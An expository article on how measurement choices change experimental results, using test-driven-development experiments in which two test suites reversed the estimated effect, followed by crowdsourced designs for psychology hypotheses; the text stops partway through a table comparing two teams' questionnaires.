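# How the choice of measurement changes experimental results, and what must be reported so that others can reproduce them

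## From an abstract outcome to a number

Measurement means assigning numbers to things by a systematic procedure. A person's height can be measured directly with a tape measure, but many of the outcomes that matter most to researchers cannot be observed directly, such as the quality of a program, the severity of someone's depression, or the reasoning ability of an AI system. Researchers instead observe something else, such as failed tests or answers to a questionnaire, and draw conclusions about the outcome from that. Two teams may choose different substitutes, each for good reasons, and reach different findings from the same material. Anyone who wants to check or repeat an experiment therefore needs to know how the researchers got from the outcome to the number, often in more detail than the published article gives.

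Researchers usually call such an unobservable attribute a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Researchers have since extended the term beyond people. In software engineering, for example, *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity* (2023) applies it to usability, maintainability and other aspects of quality that can be measured only through indicators. Operationalization is the set of decisions that turns a construct into a concrete measuring procedure.

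### The decisions behind one score

One example is the claim that test-driven development (TDD) improves software quality. In TDD, a programmer writes an automated test for a small piece of behaviour before writing the code that passes it. In a typical experiment, programmers use TDD in one condition and the more familiar order, code before tests, in the other. The researchers then compare the quality of the code. Uyaguari, Acuña and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant information in TDD experiment reporting*, break the claim down into the choices an experimenter has to make. One choice concerns the cause, because TDD might mean only writing tests first or might also include refactoring, which is tidying code that already works. Most of the other choices concern the outcome.

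"Quality" is too broad a term. The international standard (ISO/IEC, 2023) divides software product quality into nine characteristics, including functional suitability and compatibility, and a program can do well on one and badly on another. TDD experiments often measure external quality, which is whether the program does everything in the specification and does it correctly. A favourable result on that measure does not show, for example, how easily another programmer could maintain the code.

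External quality still needs an indicator, something observable that stands for it. Researchers might use the share of tests that the code passes, the number of requirements it meets, or the number of defects that later turn up in a bug tracker. If they choose tests, they also need an instrument, which is whatever produces the score. Here it is a test suite, a collection of small programs that run parts of the participant's code and compare the output with the correct answer. Each comparison is called an assertion. There is no standard suite, so researchers write their own for each programming task, and using two different suites for the same tasks has led to opposite conclusions about TDD. Instruments that share a name can also differ. *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics* (2026) describes software tools that implement a metric of the same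 name differently and return different values for the same code.

The measurer is the person or program that applies the test suite, and this work can require judgment. In an example from Uyaguari and colleagues, the tests call a function named getThrow1, but the participant has named it getfirstThrowValue. The test fails, even though the function may work correctly. The measurer can leave the code alone and record a failure, rename the function, or study the participant's whole solution and rework it until the tests can run on it. All three choices are defensible, but they give different scores. A protocol is the written set of steps for applying the instrument, including how to resolve such problems. Without one, two careful measurers can score the same program differently even if neither makes a mistake.

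The last choice is how to combine the results. Uyaguari and colleagues describe an experiment that split each programming task into subtasks and used this rule:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{1}{\text{subtasks tackled}} \sum_{\text{subtasks tackled}} \frac{\text{assertions passed}}{\text{all assertions}}$$

A subtask counts as tackled if the code passes at least one of its assertions, and the quality score averages only the tackled subtasks. Suppose that, in a task with eight subtasks, Ana completes two perfectly and never starts the rest, while Ben works on all eight and passes 80% of the assertions in each. Ana scores 100% and Ben scores 80%. If the researchers divided by all eight subtasks instead, Ana would drop to 25% and Ben would stay at 80%. The researchers had a reason to leave unattempted work out of the quality score, because they measured productivity separately, but a reader who saw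 only the word "quality" would be unlikely to guess the rule. Questionnaires allow even more ways to compute a score. In *Measurement Schmeasurement*, an article on questionable measurement practices in psychology, Flake and Fried (2020) count 1,023 different sum scores that a researcher could compute from ten items by adding up different subsets.

The programs that Ana and Ben delivered are the raw data, the material before any scoring. The percentages are derived data, the scores used in the statistical analysis. Usage varies, and Uyaguari and colleagues call the list of passes and failures "raw data". But that list already depends on one particular suite and on whatever repairs the measurer made, so nobody can use it to find out what a different suite would have shown.

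### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same score. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting that score as a measure of the named construct. A measure can easily be highly reliable but have almost no construct validity.

Suppose a team measures program quality by having a script count lines of code, on the theory that thorough programmers write more. Program A has 120 lines and meets all 20 of its requirements. Program B has 300 lines and meets 8. The measurement is reliable, because the script will return the same counts next year on another machine, but it ranks the two programs in the wrong order. Repeating the count would not reveal this error. Finding it requires a different kind of evidence, in this case the check against the requirements.

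Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, built a method of validation on this point. They treated reliability as the agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as the agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Much of the older data they re-examined showed poor validity. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty and other traits, and a word-association test was meant to measure the same traits. The courtesy ratings had a reliability of .82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But they correlated at .74 with the classmates' ratings of honesty, and at only .13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. Some of that gap is due to the word-association test, whose own reliability for courtesy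 was only .28. Even so, reliabilities that low would allow a correlation of up to about .48, far above .13. The children were rating something consistently, possibly how much they liked each other, but there is little sign that it was courtesy in particular.

A test's reliability depends on what one repeats. The Implicit Association Test infers people's attitudes from how fast they sort words and pictures. In *The Measurement Crisis*, Willigers reports a reliability of .80 for the agreement among the test's parts, but only .50 when the same people retake it later. Researchers still disagree about what the test measures.

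When a trustworthy criterion exists, researchers can validate a test by correlating its scores with that criterion. Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with tests of things nobody can observe, for which no such criterion exists. They imagined a test whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also correlate at .68 with an established anxiety scale and at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which counts against ambition. No single figure settles which trait the test measures, so the argument rests on the whole pattern, including the absence of correlations that an anxiety test should not show.

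The same paper warns that when two tests of one construct fail to correlate as expected, the correlation alone does not show whether the fault lies with one test, the other, or the idea of the construct. The older or more prestigious measure may be the one at fault. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted early thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with it. Thermometers proved so much more regular that people now trust them over touch when the two disagree.

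### One procedure or several

An earlier school of thought, later called operationalism, would have denied that there was a problem here. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) held that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" by which we measure it. On this view, length measured with a rod and length measured with light signals are strictly two concepts and should have two names. Bridgman was a physicist writing with relativity in mind. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either were simultaneous or were not, without asking how anyone would determine it, until Einstein showed that the answer depends on the observer's motion.

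Applied to software, operationalism would make each test suite define its own kind of quality. If TDD raised scores on one suite and lowered them on another, the results would not contradict each other, because the suites would measure different things. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains, a procedure that defines its concept is automatically valid, so it makes no sense to ask whether it measures the right thing. Even the script that counts lines would be a valid measure of quality. The philosopher Carl Hempel also objected that concepts would multiply endlessly and science would lose the connections between them. Bridgman later conceded that equating meaning with operations had gone too far.

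Any score mixes the trait being measured with features of the method, and a researcher with only one method cannot separate the two. Campbell and Fiske therefore asked for at least two measures of each construct, as different from each other as possible, and took what the measures had in common as the best evidence of the construct. This approach, which they called multiple operationalism, requires the measures to converge to some degree but not to agree completely. Crano, Brewer and Lac, in *Measuring Concepts*, also recommend using several measures because the translation from concept to procedure is always incomplete. Software research has been slow to adopt this practice, and *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) lists the limited use of multiple measures among the problems that undermine the field's credibility.

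Campbell and Fiske's view fits what experimenters claim. Experimenters who study TDD make claims about quality, not just about scores on one test suite, so it matters whether another reasonable suite would give the same result. But one part of operationalism is worth keeping, Bridgman's rule that no detail of a procedure may be dismissed as irrelevant until experiment has shown that it is. The acceleration of the rod turns out not to matter when measuring a house, but a detail as small as a function's name does affect a program's score.

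### When measurement error changes the estimated effect

An experiment compares conditions, so an instrument can be badly wrong and still do no harm, provided it is wrong by the same amount on both sides. Call the two conditions A and B. The average score in each is the true average plus the instrument's average error there, its bias. Subtracting one average from the other gives

$$\text{estimated effect} = \text{true effect} + (\text{bias}_A - \text{bias}_B)$$

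Ackerman, Siddique and Stuart (2019), in *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction*, derive this result for clinical trials. It holds on average, but any single experiment also varies by chance. Some invented numbers for TDD (condition A) and the usual order of work (condition B) illustrate its consequences.

| | TDD | Usual order | Effect of TDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average quality | 65 | 60 | +5 |
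| Scores 10 points too low in both conditions | 55 | 50 | +5 |
| Scores 12 points too low for TDD, 2 too low for the usual order | 53 | 58 | −5 |

If a measurement is biased equally in both groups, the bias cancels when they are compared. Here the bias differs by ten points between the groups, which makes a real improvement look like a loss. Measurement error that differs between groups in this way is condition-dependent error, and randomly assigning people to conditions does not remove it.

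Random error, which pushes individual scores up or down with no tendency either way, makes a real effect easier to miss. In *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated 50,000 small trials of an iron supplement with a true effect of 6.9 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood. When they added random error, the average estimate stayed at about 6.9, but the results of individual trials varied more, and the share that missed the effect rose from roughly 20% to 38%. When they also made every reading 5% too high, the average estimate rose only to 7.2. When they applied the 5% error to the supplement group alone, it rose to 13.3, because haemoglobin in that group averaged about 127 grams per litre, and 5% of 127 is more than 6, nearly as large as the effect itself. If the supplement had no effect, 48% of trials with this one-sided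 error would have reported one, against the 5% that researchers normally accept.

Random error leaves the average effect unchanged, except when the effect is expressed in standard deviations, as it often is in fields without natural units. Random error inflates the standard deviation, which makes the standardized effect smaller. Gilbert (2025), in *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference*, shows that this multiplies the standardized effect by the square root of the reliability. At a reliability of .64, a true effect of 0.50 standard deviations appears as 0.40.

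*Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) describes two causes of unequal bias. Assessors or patients who know which treatment was given may judge the outcome differently, and the treatment itself may make the outcome easier or harder to detect. The second can occur even with perfect blinding. In diet trials, *Characterizing Measurement Error in Dietary Sodium in Longitudinal Intervention Studies* found that the error in measured salt intake can differ between treatment conditions and over time. Something similar could happen in a software experiment if TDD led programmers to pick function names that happen to fit the researchers' tests.

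Researchers cannot work out the biases from the scores alone, because they don't know the true values. In nutrition, they can run a separate study that compares people's reports with their urine samples, although, as Ackerman and colleagues point out, such studies usually cover only people under control conditions. Software quality has no comparable reference measure, but researchers can score the same material with two instruments. If both are meant to measure the same construct, both estimates include the same true effect. Any difference between the estimates beyond random scoring error must then come from condition-dependent error in at least one instrument, though the difference does not show which.

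### Recalculation, re-measurement and replication

Recalculation means rerunning the reported analysis on the same derived data. It requires a table of the scores, with the condition and participant for each, and a description of the analysis exact enough to follow, preferably the code. Recalculation will reveal arithmetic errors and unreported statistical choices, but it cannot reveal a biased instrument because it starts from the biased scores.

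Re-measurement means scoring the same raw data again, with the same instrument or another one. The original authors have to release that data, such as the programs that participants wrote, each labeled with its condition, or the answers to every item of a questionnaire. Totals are not enough. Gilbert notes, for instance, that checking whether questionnaire items work the same way in the treatment and control groups requires item-level data. The second team also needs the instrument and protocol if it repeats the original scoring, or the task description given to participants if it builds an alternative instrument. Because the people and their work stay fixed, a changed result can be traced to the scoring, which makes re-measurement the most direct test of whether a finding depends on its instrument.

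Replication means running the study again with new participants, systems or samples. It doesn't require the old data, but it does require the tasks, the exact definition of the treatment, the instrument and the protocol. If the original test suite was never published, the new team has to write its own, and a different result has at least two possible explanations: the new participants and the new suite. If the original team had released the programs from its study, scoring them with the new suite would help separate these explanations.

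## Test-driven development: two test suites score the same code

Uyaguari and colleagues rescored the programs from an earlier experiment on test-driven development (TDD). The TDD programs scored better than the others with one test suite and worse with a second. The team also varied who measured the programs and how much that person could change a program before testing it. The participants' code and both suites are public, so anyone can repeat the scoring.

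### The experiment at F-Secure

Twenty-four professional developers at F-Secure, a computer security company with offices in Oulu, Helsinki and Kuala Lumpur, wrote the programs. *An Industry Experiment on the Effects of Test-Driven Development* describes the experiment, which Tosun, Dieste and colleagues ran in 2013 as part of a three-day training course. Most of the developers had at least six years of programming experience, but none had used TDD in their work.

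Tosun and colleagues compared TDD with incremental test-last development ("test-last" from here on), in which programmers also work in small steps but write each piece of code before its tests. The researchers chose this comparison because programmers who leave all testing to the end tend not to test at all, and the experiment would then have compared TDD with no testing.

All the developers did the same tasks in the same order. On the first day they used test-last to write Mars Rover, a program that moves an imaginary vehicle around a grid with obstacles. After a lecture and exercises on TDD, they used TDD to write Bowling Scorekeeper, which calculates the score of a bowling game. They also used TDD for a third, harder task, adding functions to an existing music application. Uyaguari and colleagues left this third task out of their re-measurement, so they compared Mars Rover programs written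 test-last with bowling programs written using TDD.

Tosun and colleagues calculated quality by the rule in the previous section, averaging the share of assertions passed over the subtasks that a developer had tackled. Quality averaged 53.9% for test-last and 76.0% for TDD. The 22-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.36, where the usual threshold is 0.05), and the team concluded that the development method had no significant effect on quality.

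For the re-measurement, the published version of the article by Uyaguari and colleagues gives a slightly different rule:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{assertions passed in all tackled subtasks}}{\text{all assertions in those subtasks}}$$

Under this rule, a subtask with ten assertions counts for more than a subtask with two. The article's example uses the first two bowling subtasks, which have two and three assertions. A programmer who has only written code to store a turn's two throws passes one of the first two assertions and scores 50%. The programmer then adds a crude first version of the method that calculates a turn's score, which passes one of the next three assertions. Because the second subtask now counts as tackled, the quality score drops to two out of five, or 40%, even though the program does more than before.

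### Two suites with nearly the same coverage

The first suite came from earlier experiments and was written ad hoc, which here means that the testers read the requirements and used their own judgment about what to test. The second suite came from a master's thesis and follows a textbook technique called equivalence partitioning, in which the tester divides all possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and tests one value from each. In bowling, a throw can knock down between 0 and 10 pins, so a tester might try 4 as a valid input and −1 and 11 as invalid ones. The technique requires tests for the invalid classes, which someone working from the requirements alone might not think to write.

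Software testers often judge a suite by its coverage. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of its branches, such as the two sides of an if-else, that they run. In *Test cases as a measurement instrument in experimentation*, Dieste, Uyaguari and colleagues (2021) ran both suites on correct solutions to the two tasks and found little difference in coverage.

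| Task | Suite | Assertions | Statement coverage | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Rover | Ad hoc | 89 | 100% | 88.1% |
| Mars Rover | Partitioning | 32 | 100% | 94.4% |
| Bowling Scorekeeper | Ad hoc | 55 | 100% | 100% |
| Bowling Scorekeeper | Partitioning | 72 | 96.5% | 94.4% |

A researcher could reasonably have picked either suite based on these figures. But coverage only measures which parts of the code ran, not how many assertions, and therefore how many points, depend on each thing the program does.

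When Uyaguari and colleagues scored the 48 F-Secure programs with both suites, they got the following averages, in percentage points.

| | Test-last, Mars Rover | TDD, Bowling Scorekeeper | Effect of TDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc suite | 63.72 | 85.65 | +21.93 |
| Partitioning suite | 42.58 | 29.74 | −12.84 |
| Ad hoc minus partitioning | 21.14 | 55.91 | 34.77 |

Both effects are statistically significant at the 5% level, so researchers would have reported that TDD improves quality if they had used only the ad hoc suite, and that it reduces quality if they had used only the partitioning suite.

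The statistical significance of the two effects deserves less weight than their opposite signs. The partitioning effect is barely significant, at 2.02 standard errors from zero against a threshold of about 2.01. The ad hoc effect of 21.93 is almost the same size as the 22-point gap that Tosun and colleagues found not significant. They compared each developer's programs with one another and corrected for multiple comparisons, while Uyaguari and colleagues used a simpler model that treats the 48 scores as if they came from 48 different people.

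### Comparing two instruments: the Bland-Altman method

Researchers often use correlation to check whether two instruments agree, but scores can correlate strongly and still differ widely. If one suite gave every program half the score that the other gave, the correlation would be perfect even though the suites agreed only on the ranking. Dieste and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with the same two suites in two other experiments. The quality scores were far apart even though their correlations, .41 in one experiment and .72 in the other, suggested fair agreement.

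The medical statisticians Bland and Altman proposed an alternative in 1986, and it has become the standard way of comparing measuring instruments in medicine. It works with the differences between the two scores. For each program $i$, the researcher subtracts one suite's score from the other's:

$$d_i = \text{ad hoc score}_i - \text{partitioning score}_i$$

The mean of these differences, $\bar{d}$, shows how much higher one instrument reads on average. Their standard deviation, $s_d$, shows how much the difference varies from program to program. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them fall between the limits

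$$\bar{d} - 2s_d \quad \text{and} \quad \bar{d} + 2s_d$$

The researcher then plots each program's difference against the average of its two scores, with horizontal lines at the mean difference and the two limits. The plot shows patterns that can't be seen from those three numbers alone, such as two instruments agreeing on poor programs but diverging on good ones.

For the Mars Rover programs at F-Secure, the ad hoc suite scored 21.14 points higher on average, with limits 32.98 points to either side. A single program could therefore score anywhere from about 12 points lower with the ad hoc suite to 54 points higher. For the bowling programs the average difference was 55.91 points, with limits only 17.64 points to either side, so nearly every bowling program scored at least 38 points higher with the ad hoc suite. (The article prints the average as 59.91 in one place, but only 55.91 agrees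 with its other figures.)

These averages account for the whole reversal. Switching from the partitioning suite to the ad hoc suite adds 21.14 points to the test-last average and 55.91 points to the TDD average. TDD gains the difference:

$$55.91 - 21.14 = 34.77$$

$$-12.84 + 34.77 = 21.93$$

These results are a real example of the condition-dependent error from the previous section. As before, the difference between the two suites' results does not by itself show which suite is more accurate.

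Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. The limits imply a standard error of just under 4 points, which puts the 34.77 about nine standard errors from zero. The contradiction between the suites is therefore much more certain than either effect. An experiment with more developers would have estimated both effects more precisely, but they would probably still have had opposite signs.

### Changing the code before testing it

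A measurer can respond in three ways when a program does not fit the tests (see the previous section). Uyaguari and colleagues compared the results of all three, using the ad hoc suite each time.

In the strictest version, the measurer does not even add a missing semicolon. In a syntactic intervention, the measurer repairs superficial mismatches in names, output formats and missing starting values. In a semantic intervention, the measurer reworks the solution to fit the tests. For example, some developers kept the bonus points in bowling inside the list of turns, while the tests expected a separate variable. Their solution was valid, but a measurer had to understand it before connecting it to the tests.

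Fernando Uyaguari measured all 48 programs in all three ways. Davide Fucci, who had taken the measurements in the original experiment, then did the same independently. The two columns of averages below are from Uyaguari's measurements.

| Changes to the code | Test-last, Mars Rover | TDD, Bowling Scorekeeper | Effect of TDD (Uyaguari) | Effect of TDD (Fucci) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.57 | 77.09 | 49.52 | 50.56 |
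| Syntactic | 63.72 | 85.65 | 21.93 | 20.53 |
| Semantic | 73.35 | 89.50 | 16.15 | 14.22 |

TDD scores higher in every row, and every effect is statistically significant. But the gain ranges from 16 to 50 points, which would matter to someone deciding whether to retrain a department.

The effect shrinks because syntactic repairs raised the average score of the Mars Rover programs by 36 points and that of the bowling programs by only 9. Before the repairs, many of the Mars Rover programs probably scored badly because the tests could not reach code that worked. The scores in the original article also suggest an all-or-nothing pattern, since about a quarter of the Mars Rover programs scored 0% and about a quarter scored 100%. The Mars Rover programs may have gained more from repairs because the researchers gave developers less starting code for that task, a single class of 8 lines, compared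 with two classes totalling 51 lines for bowling. Developers who start with the expected function names have less need to invent their own.

Leaving the code alone produced the largest effect in this case, and much of that effect seems to come from naming, although the option looks the most objective because the measurer has nothing to decide. Uyaguari and colleagues call it dysfunctional and advise against it. They compare it to marking a student's exercise zero at a glance and finding on a second reading that it is good. Choosing between syntactic and semantic changes is harder, because unusual solutions get more credit with semantic changes, but the scores also depend more on the measurer's judgment.

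### Two measurers

The measured effect of TDD hardly depended on who did the measuring. Averaged over the three kinds of intervention, it was 29.20 points in Uyaguari's measurements and 28.44 in Fucci's, a difference of 0.76. This surprised Uyaguari and colleagues, who had expected the measurer to matter a good deal, since different people would probably make different repairs.

The two measurers often disagreed widely on single programs. The Bland-Altman limits were about 40 points either side of an average difference of only 2, so a program that one measurer scored at 60% might have received anything from 20% to 100% from the other. The estimated effects agreed because the disagreements went in both directions and did not favour either condition. This was only random error for the experiment, but it would be a serious problem for a company that used the same scores to decide which developers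 to promote.

The measurers disagreed even when neither had changed the code. A test suite returns the same result every time it runs on the same program, so the suites could not have caused these differences. Uyaguari and colleagues suspect mistakes in loading the programs, running the tests or copying the results. The semantic interventions, which depend most on the measurer's judgment, produced the least disagreement.

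The choice of measurer may still matter in TDD experiments, because this comparison involved only two people. Both were doctoral students at the time and had already measured programs for other experiments, so they may have shared habits that an outsider would lack. The close match between their results was also partly luck. When two measurers differ by up to 40 points on individual programs, their estimates of the effect in an experiment with 24 programs per condition will typically differ by 5 or 6 points by chance alone.

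Neither measurer could have been blind to the condition, because the task revealed which method the programmer had used. Members of the team recall putting more effort into testing the code of people they thought were capable programmers. A measurer who expected TDD to work might likewise put more effort into testing TDD code, which could raise its scores. Unlike random disagreement between measurers, this would change the estimated effect of TDD. Uyaguari and colleagues recommend hiding the condition from the measurer wherever possible, which requires an experiment that uses both methods with the same task.

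### A disagreement about TDD or about the tasks?

At F-Secure, the task and the day changed along with the method. The differences of 21.93 and −12.84 therefore compare bowling programs written with TDD to Mars Rover programs written with test-last, and don't isolate the effect of TDD. The two suites might give opposite results only because they differ on which task the developers did better.

Tosun and colleagues knew about this problem and accepted it. The usual remedy is a crossover design, in which half the participants do task A with the first method and task B with the second, and the other half swap the tasks. But all the developers took the course together, and the researchers feared that those who had done a task would describe it to colleagues who had yet to do it, which would favour whichever method came second. They judged this a greater danger than tying each method to one task,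 and they picked two tasks that seemed about equally difficult.

Dieste and colleagues had data that could separate the two explanations. They used the same two suites on crossover experiments at two other companies, which they call PT and EC, with 17 and 20 programmers. In a crossover, each method is used on both tasks, so a suite that gives bowling programs lower scores lowers the scores of both methods equally. With the F-Secure figures, the ad hoc suite would add the average of 21.14 and 55.91, about 38.5 points, to both TDD and test-last, and this increase would cancel when the methods are compared.

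The results fit this expectation. At both companies, the effect of TDD had the same sign with either suite and was never statistically significant, while the effect of the task changed sign between suites. The figures for PT follow, with standard errors in brackets.

| PT, percentage points | Ad hoc suite | Partitioning suite |
|---|---|---|
| TDD compared with test-last | −15.93 (9.44) | −6.30 (5.05) |
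| Mars Rover compared with Bowling Scorekeeper | −24.47 (9.44) | +20.99 (5.05) |

The PT programmers scored 24 points higher on bowling than on Mars Rover with the ad hoc suite, but 21 points lower with the partitioning suite. At F-Secure, the difference attributed to TDD was 22 points in favour of the bowling programs with the ad hoc suite and 13 points against them with the partitioning suite. A difference between the tasks could therefore account for the whole F-Secure reversal even if TDD had no effect.

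The F-Secure results show that changing the test suite can reverse the outcome of an experiment in which each condition has its own task. They are not evidence that the effect of TDD itself reverses, and the crossover experiments suggest that it may not. Crossover designs are common in TDD research, so many published results may be less sensitive to the choice of suite than the F-Secure results suggest.

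Experiments with a single task are safer, but the choice of test suite can still affect their results. Uyaguari and colleagues argue that suites do no harm in such experiments because a suite is bound to behave the same way in both conditions. That is true only if the two methods lead to the same kinds of mistakes. If writing tests first made programmers think more about invalid inputs, TDD's advantage would show up in scores from the partitioning suite but mostly not in those from the ad hoc suite. At PT the estimated loss from TDD shrank from 16 points to 6 when the suite changed. Chance could explain this, and so could the partitioning suite's narrower range of scores. But anyone who averages such percentages across published experiments would be combining numbers on different scales.

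*A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) combined 12 experiments with a total of 411 participants, all using the same tasks and the same measure of quality. People new to TDD did slightly better with test-last, but the difference was not statistically significant. The task largely determined the quality scores.

Another article on the F-Secure experiment shows how easily a change of task can go unnoticed. In *Does the performance of TDD hold across software companies and premises?*, Santos, Järvinen and colleagues (2018) report that TDD scored 4.32 points lower than test-last at F-Secure, whereas Tosun and colleagues reported that it scored 22 points higher. The 4.32-point difference was again not significant. The results differ partly because of the formula used for quality. The 2018 article defines quality as the share of all tests passed,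 including tests for subtasks that a developer never started. Tosun and colleagues use nearly the same formula for what they call productivity.

But the formula cannot be the main reason, because on the bowling task Tosun and colleagues found that TDD had much higher productivity too, at 47.6% against 23.5% for test-last. The 2018 scores, averaged over the three offices and weighted by the number of developers, are 22.5% for test-last and 15.9% for TDD. The TDD figure matches the productivity that Tosun and colleagues report for the music application. The later team therefore seems to have compared Mars Rover with the music application and left out the bowling task. Readers have to work this out from the averages, because the 2018 article refers them to the original publication for a description of the tasks. Someone who read only the two abstracts would see two results about TDD and quality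 from one company and could not tell that they concern different programs.

### Why the suites disagree, and how to check a suite in advance

To find out what was wrong with the suites, Dieste and colleagues needed programs whose true score they knew. They took bowling programs that met all the requirements, written by high-performing participants, and made versions of them with a known share of the functionality. They then compared each version's known score with its score from each suite, using the productivity measure, in which every assertion counts.

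The ad hoc suite scored some programs too high and others too low. Its scores were roughly right on average but could be far off for a single program. Dieste and colleagues attribute this mainly to redundant tests. People writing an ad hoc suite tend to write several tests that check the same thing when they think a requirement is important. These tests pass or fail together, so a programmer can gain or lose many points through one correct line or one mistake.

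The partitioning suite almost always scored programs too low, and it never gave a bowling program more than 40%, even when the program met every requirement. This is because it emphasizes invalid inputs, which programmers and people who write ad hoc tests tend to ignore. With such a low ceiling on one of the two tasks, the suite could easily make the TDD programs at F-Secure look worse than the Mars Rover programs.

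Whether the ad hoc suite is the better instrument for bowling depends on what counts as quality. The reference programs came from participants who had mostly ignored invalid inputs, and treating those programs as complete assumes that a good program need not handle such inputs. That is reasonable for a classroom exercise, but if strangers will use the software over the internet, crashing on unexpected input is a defect, and the low scores might be deserved. Uyaguari and colleagues had expected the more formal technique to solve the problem of ad hoc suites, but they concluded that neither way of writing tests is bad in itself. The tests need to match what the researchers and the participants understood the task to require.

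Both teams propose checking a suite against reference programs before the experiment begins. This is calibration, much as a laboratory checks a scale with a known weight. The researchers write programs that meet none, some or all of the requirements, run the suite on them, and compare the results:

$$\text{error} = \text{average measured score} - \text{known score}$$

If complete programs score 40%, the team can fix the suite or clarify the task before any participant writes code. Uyaguari and colleagues prefer this check to a pilot experiment because it takes less work, gives the researchers more control, and does not require a second suite for comparison.

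Calibration can also show whether programs that do more get higher scores. In the earlier bowling example, the score fell from 50% to 40% as the program improved. One assertion in that example requires a way of creating an empty turn, which the task gives no reason to write, so a sensible solution will never pass it. A perfect solution to the first two subtasks would therefore score 80%, and running the tests once on a finished program would have exposed this problem.

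An experiment with two tasks needs reference programs for both, because the F-Secure reversal came from the difference between the errors on the two tasks. The published check covers only bowling. Mars Rover would be harder to check, because its requirements are less precise and the two suites are based on quite different interpretations of them. Reference programs are also useful only if they contain the same kinds of mistakes as the programs being graded, and these may differ between students, professionals and the AI coding agents that researchers now also grade with test suites.

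When no trustworthy reference exists, Dieste and colleagues recommend using several instruments and placing more confidence in results that agree. Uyaguari and colleagues also mention averaging the results from different suites. At F-Secure, the two effects would average about +4.5 points. A reader who saw only that number would conclude that TDD makes little difference and would not learn that the two suites gave contradictory results. Reporting both effects is more informative. The researchers should still choose the suites before they see the results, or they could keep adding suites until one produced the result they wanted.

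### What 18 published experiments disclosed

Other TDD experiments may have the same problem. Uyaguari and colleagues searched for TDD experiments published up to 2021 and found 18 that measured external quality by the acceptance tests the code passed. Seven reported that TDD improved quality, two that it reduced quality, and nine that it made no difference. Reviewers had tried, without much success, to explain such conflicts by whether the studies took place in industry or at a university, or by how rigorous they were. Nobody had been able to examine the instruments as a possible cause, because most articles don't include them.

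| Information about the measurement | Experiments that do not give it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| The test cases | 15 |
| The specification of the programming task | 11 |
| Whether anyone changed the code before scoring | 11 |
| Who did the measuring | 8 |
| Who wrote the test cases | 7 |

Of the three experiments with available test cases, one has them in a master's thesis and another in a separate package of materials. No article reports the technique used to create its tests, although the reviewers inferred that eight of the suites were ad hoc. Ten of the experiments used a version of the bowling task, but their results may still be hard to compare, because the two suites differed by 56 points on bowling programs.

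The few accounts of how researchers handled the code differ widely. In three experiments, participants corrected their own programs after seeing the test results. In one of these, they continued until every test passed, so everyone's final pass rate was 100% and could not show which method produced better code. In another experiment, a researcher changed the programs so that they would run, while trying not to interfere with the participants' solutions. Two more apparently involved no changes, although the reviewers had to infer this because the tests ran automatically.

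The review's counts contain errors. It lists who wrote the F-Secure experiment's test cases as unspecified, but the article by Tosun and colleagues states that the researchers wrote the Mars Rover tests and adapted the bowling tests from an earlier experiment. The article also links to the full description of the Mars Rover task, which the review counts as missing. Such errors could make reporting look somewhat worse than it is, but they do not change the main finding, since a reader of the F-Secure article would still not know what changes, if any, the measurer had made to the code.

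Publishing the scores and the analysis code would not have filled these gaps, because anyone recalculating from the ad hoc scores would get 21.93 every time. Dieste and colleagues therefore ask researchers to also release the participants' programs, the test suites and the measurement procedure. Uyaguari and colleagues also ask for the programs as they stood after the measurer had connected them to the tests. Other researchers could then use a version-control tool to list every line the measurer had changed, and see why syntactic repairs added 36 points to the Mars Rover programs' scores but only 9 to the bowling programs' scores.

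## Psychology: many teams design a test of the same hypothesis

At F-Secure, the choice between two test suites reversed a result, but showing how widely results vary across all the instruments a competent researcher might have chosen takes many independent designs for the same hypothesis. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) collected 64 designs for five hypotheses in psychology and tried them all on participants from the same pool.

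The designs came from 15 teams of one to five people, ranging from graduate students to full professors. Each hypothesis already had support from one study, which was unpublished when the project began. The coordinators turned each hypothesis into a neutral question so that nobody would build a study to confirm it. For example, the claim that people place less trust in negotiators who open with an extreme offer became the question of whether people trust them more, less or the same. The teams did not see one another's materials and, except for the people who had contributed the original studies, did not know the earlier methods or results. Every design had to run online in five minutes or less and rely on participants' reports about themselves or their judgments. Each hypothesis had 12 or 13 designs, including the original.

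Landy and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one design per hypothesis. They ran the whole project first with 7,500 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and then again with 7,500 people from a survey firm. Because assignment was random, any difference in results between designs beyond sampling error must come from the materials.

### Two questionnaires about automatic prejudice

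One of the five questions was whether people, when asked directly, report negative automatic associations with stereotyped groups, meaning gut reactions they may not endorse. The project's *Supplements* (2019) print several teams' materials in full. Team 2 (Bauman and Mullen) and Team 3 (Hahn and Dohle) both began by explaining that automatic associations can conflict with conscious beliefs, but the two teams measured these associations differently.

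| | Team 2 | Team 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What participants rate | How much they associate old age with bad, women with family roles, fat people with bad, and gay people with bad | How negative or positive their automatic associations are with six groups, such as African Americans, White Americans, gay people and straight people |
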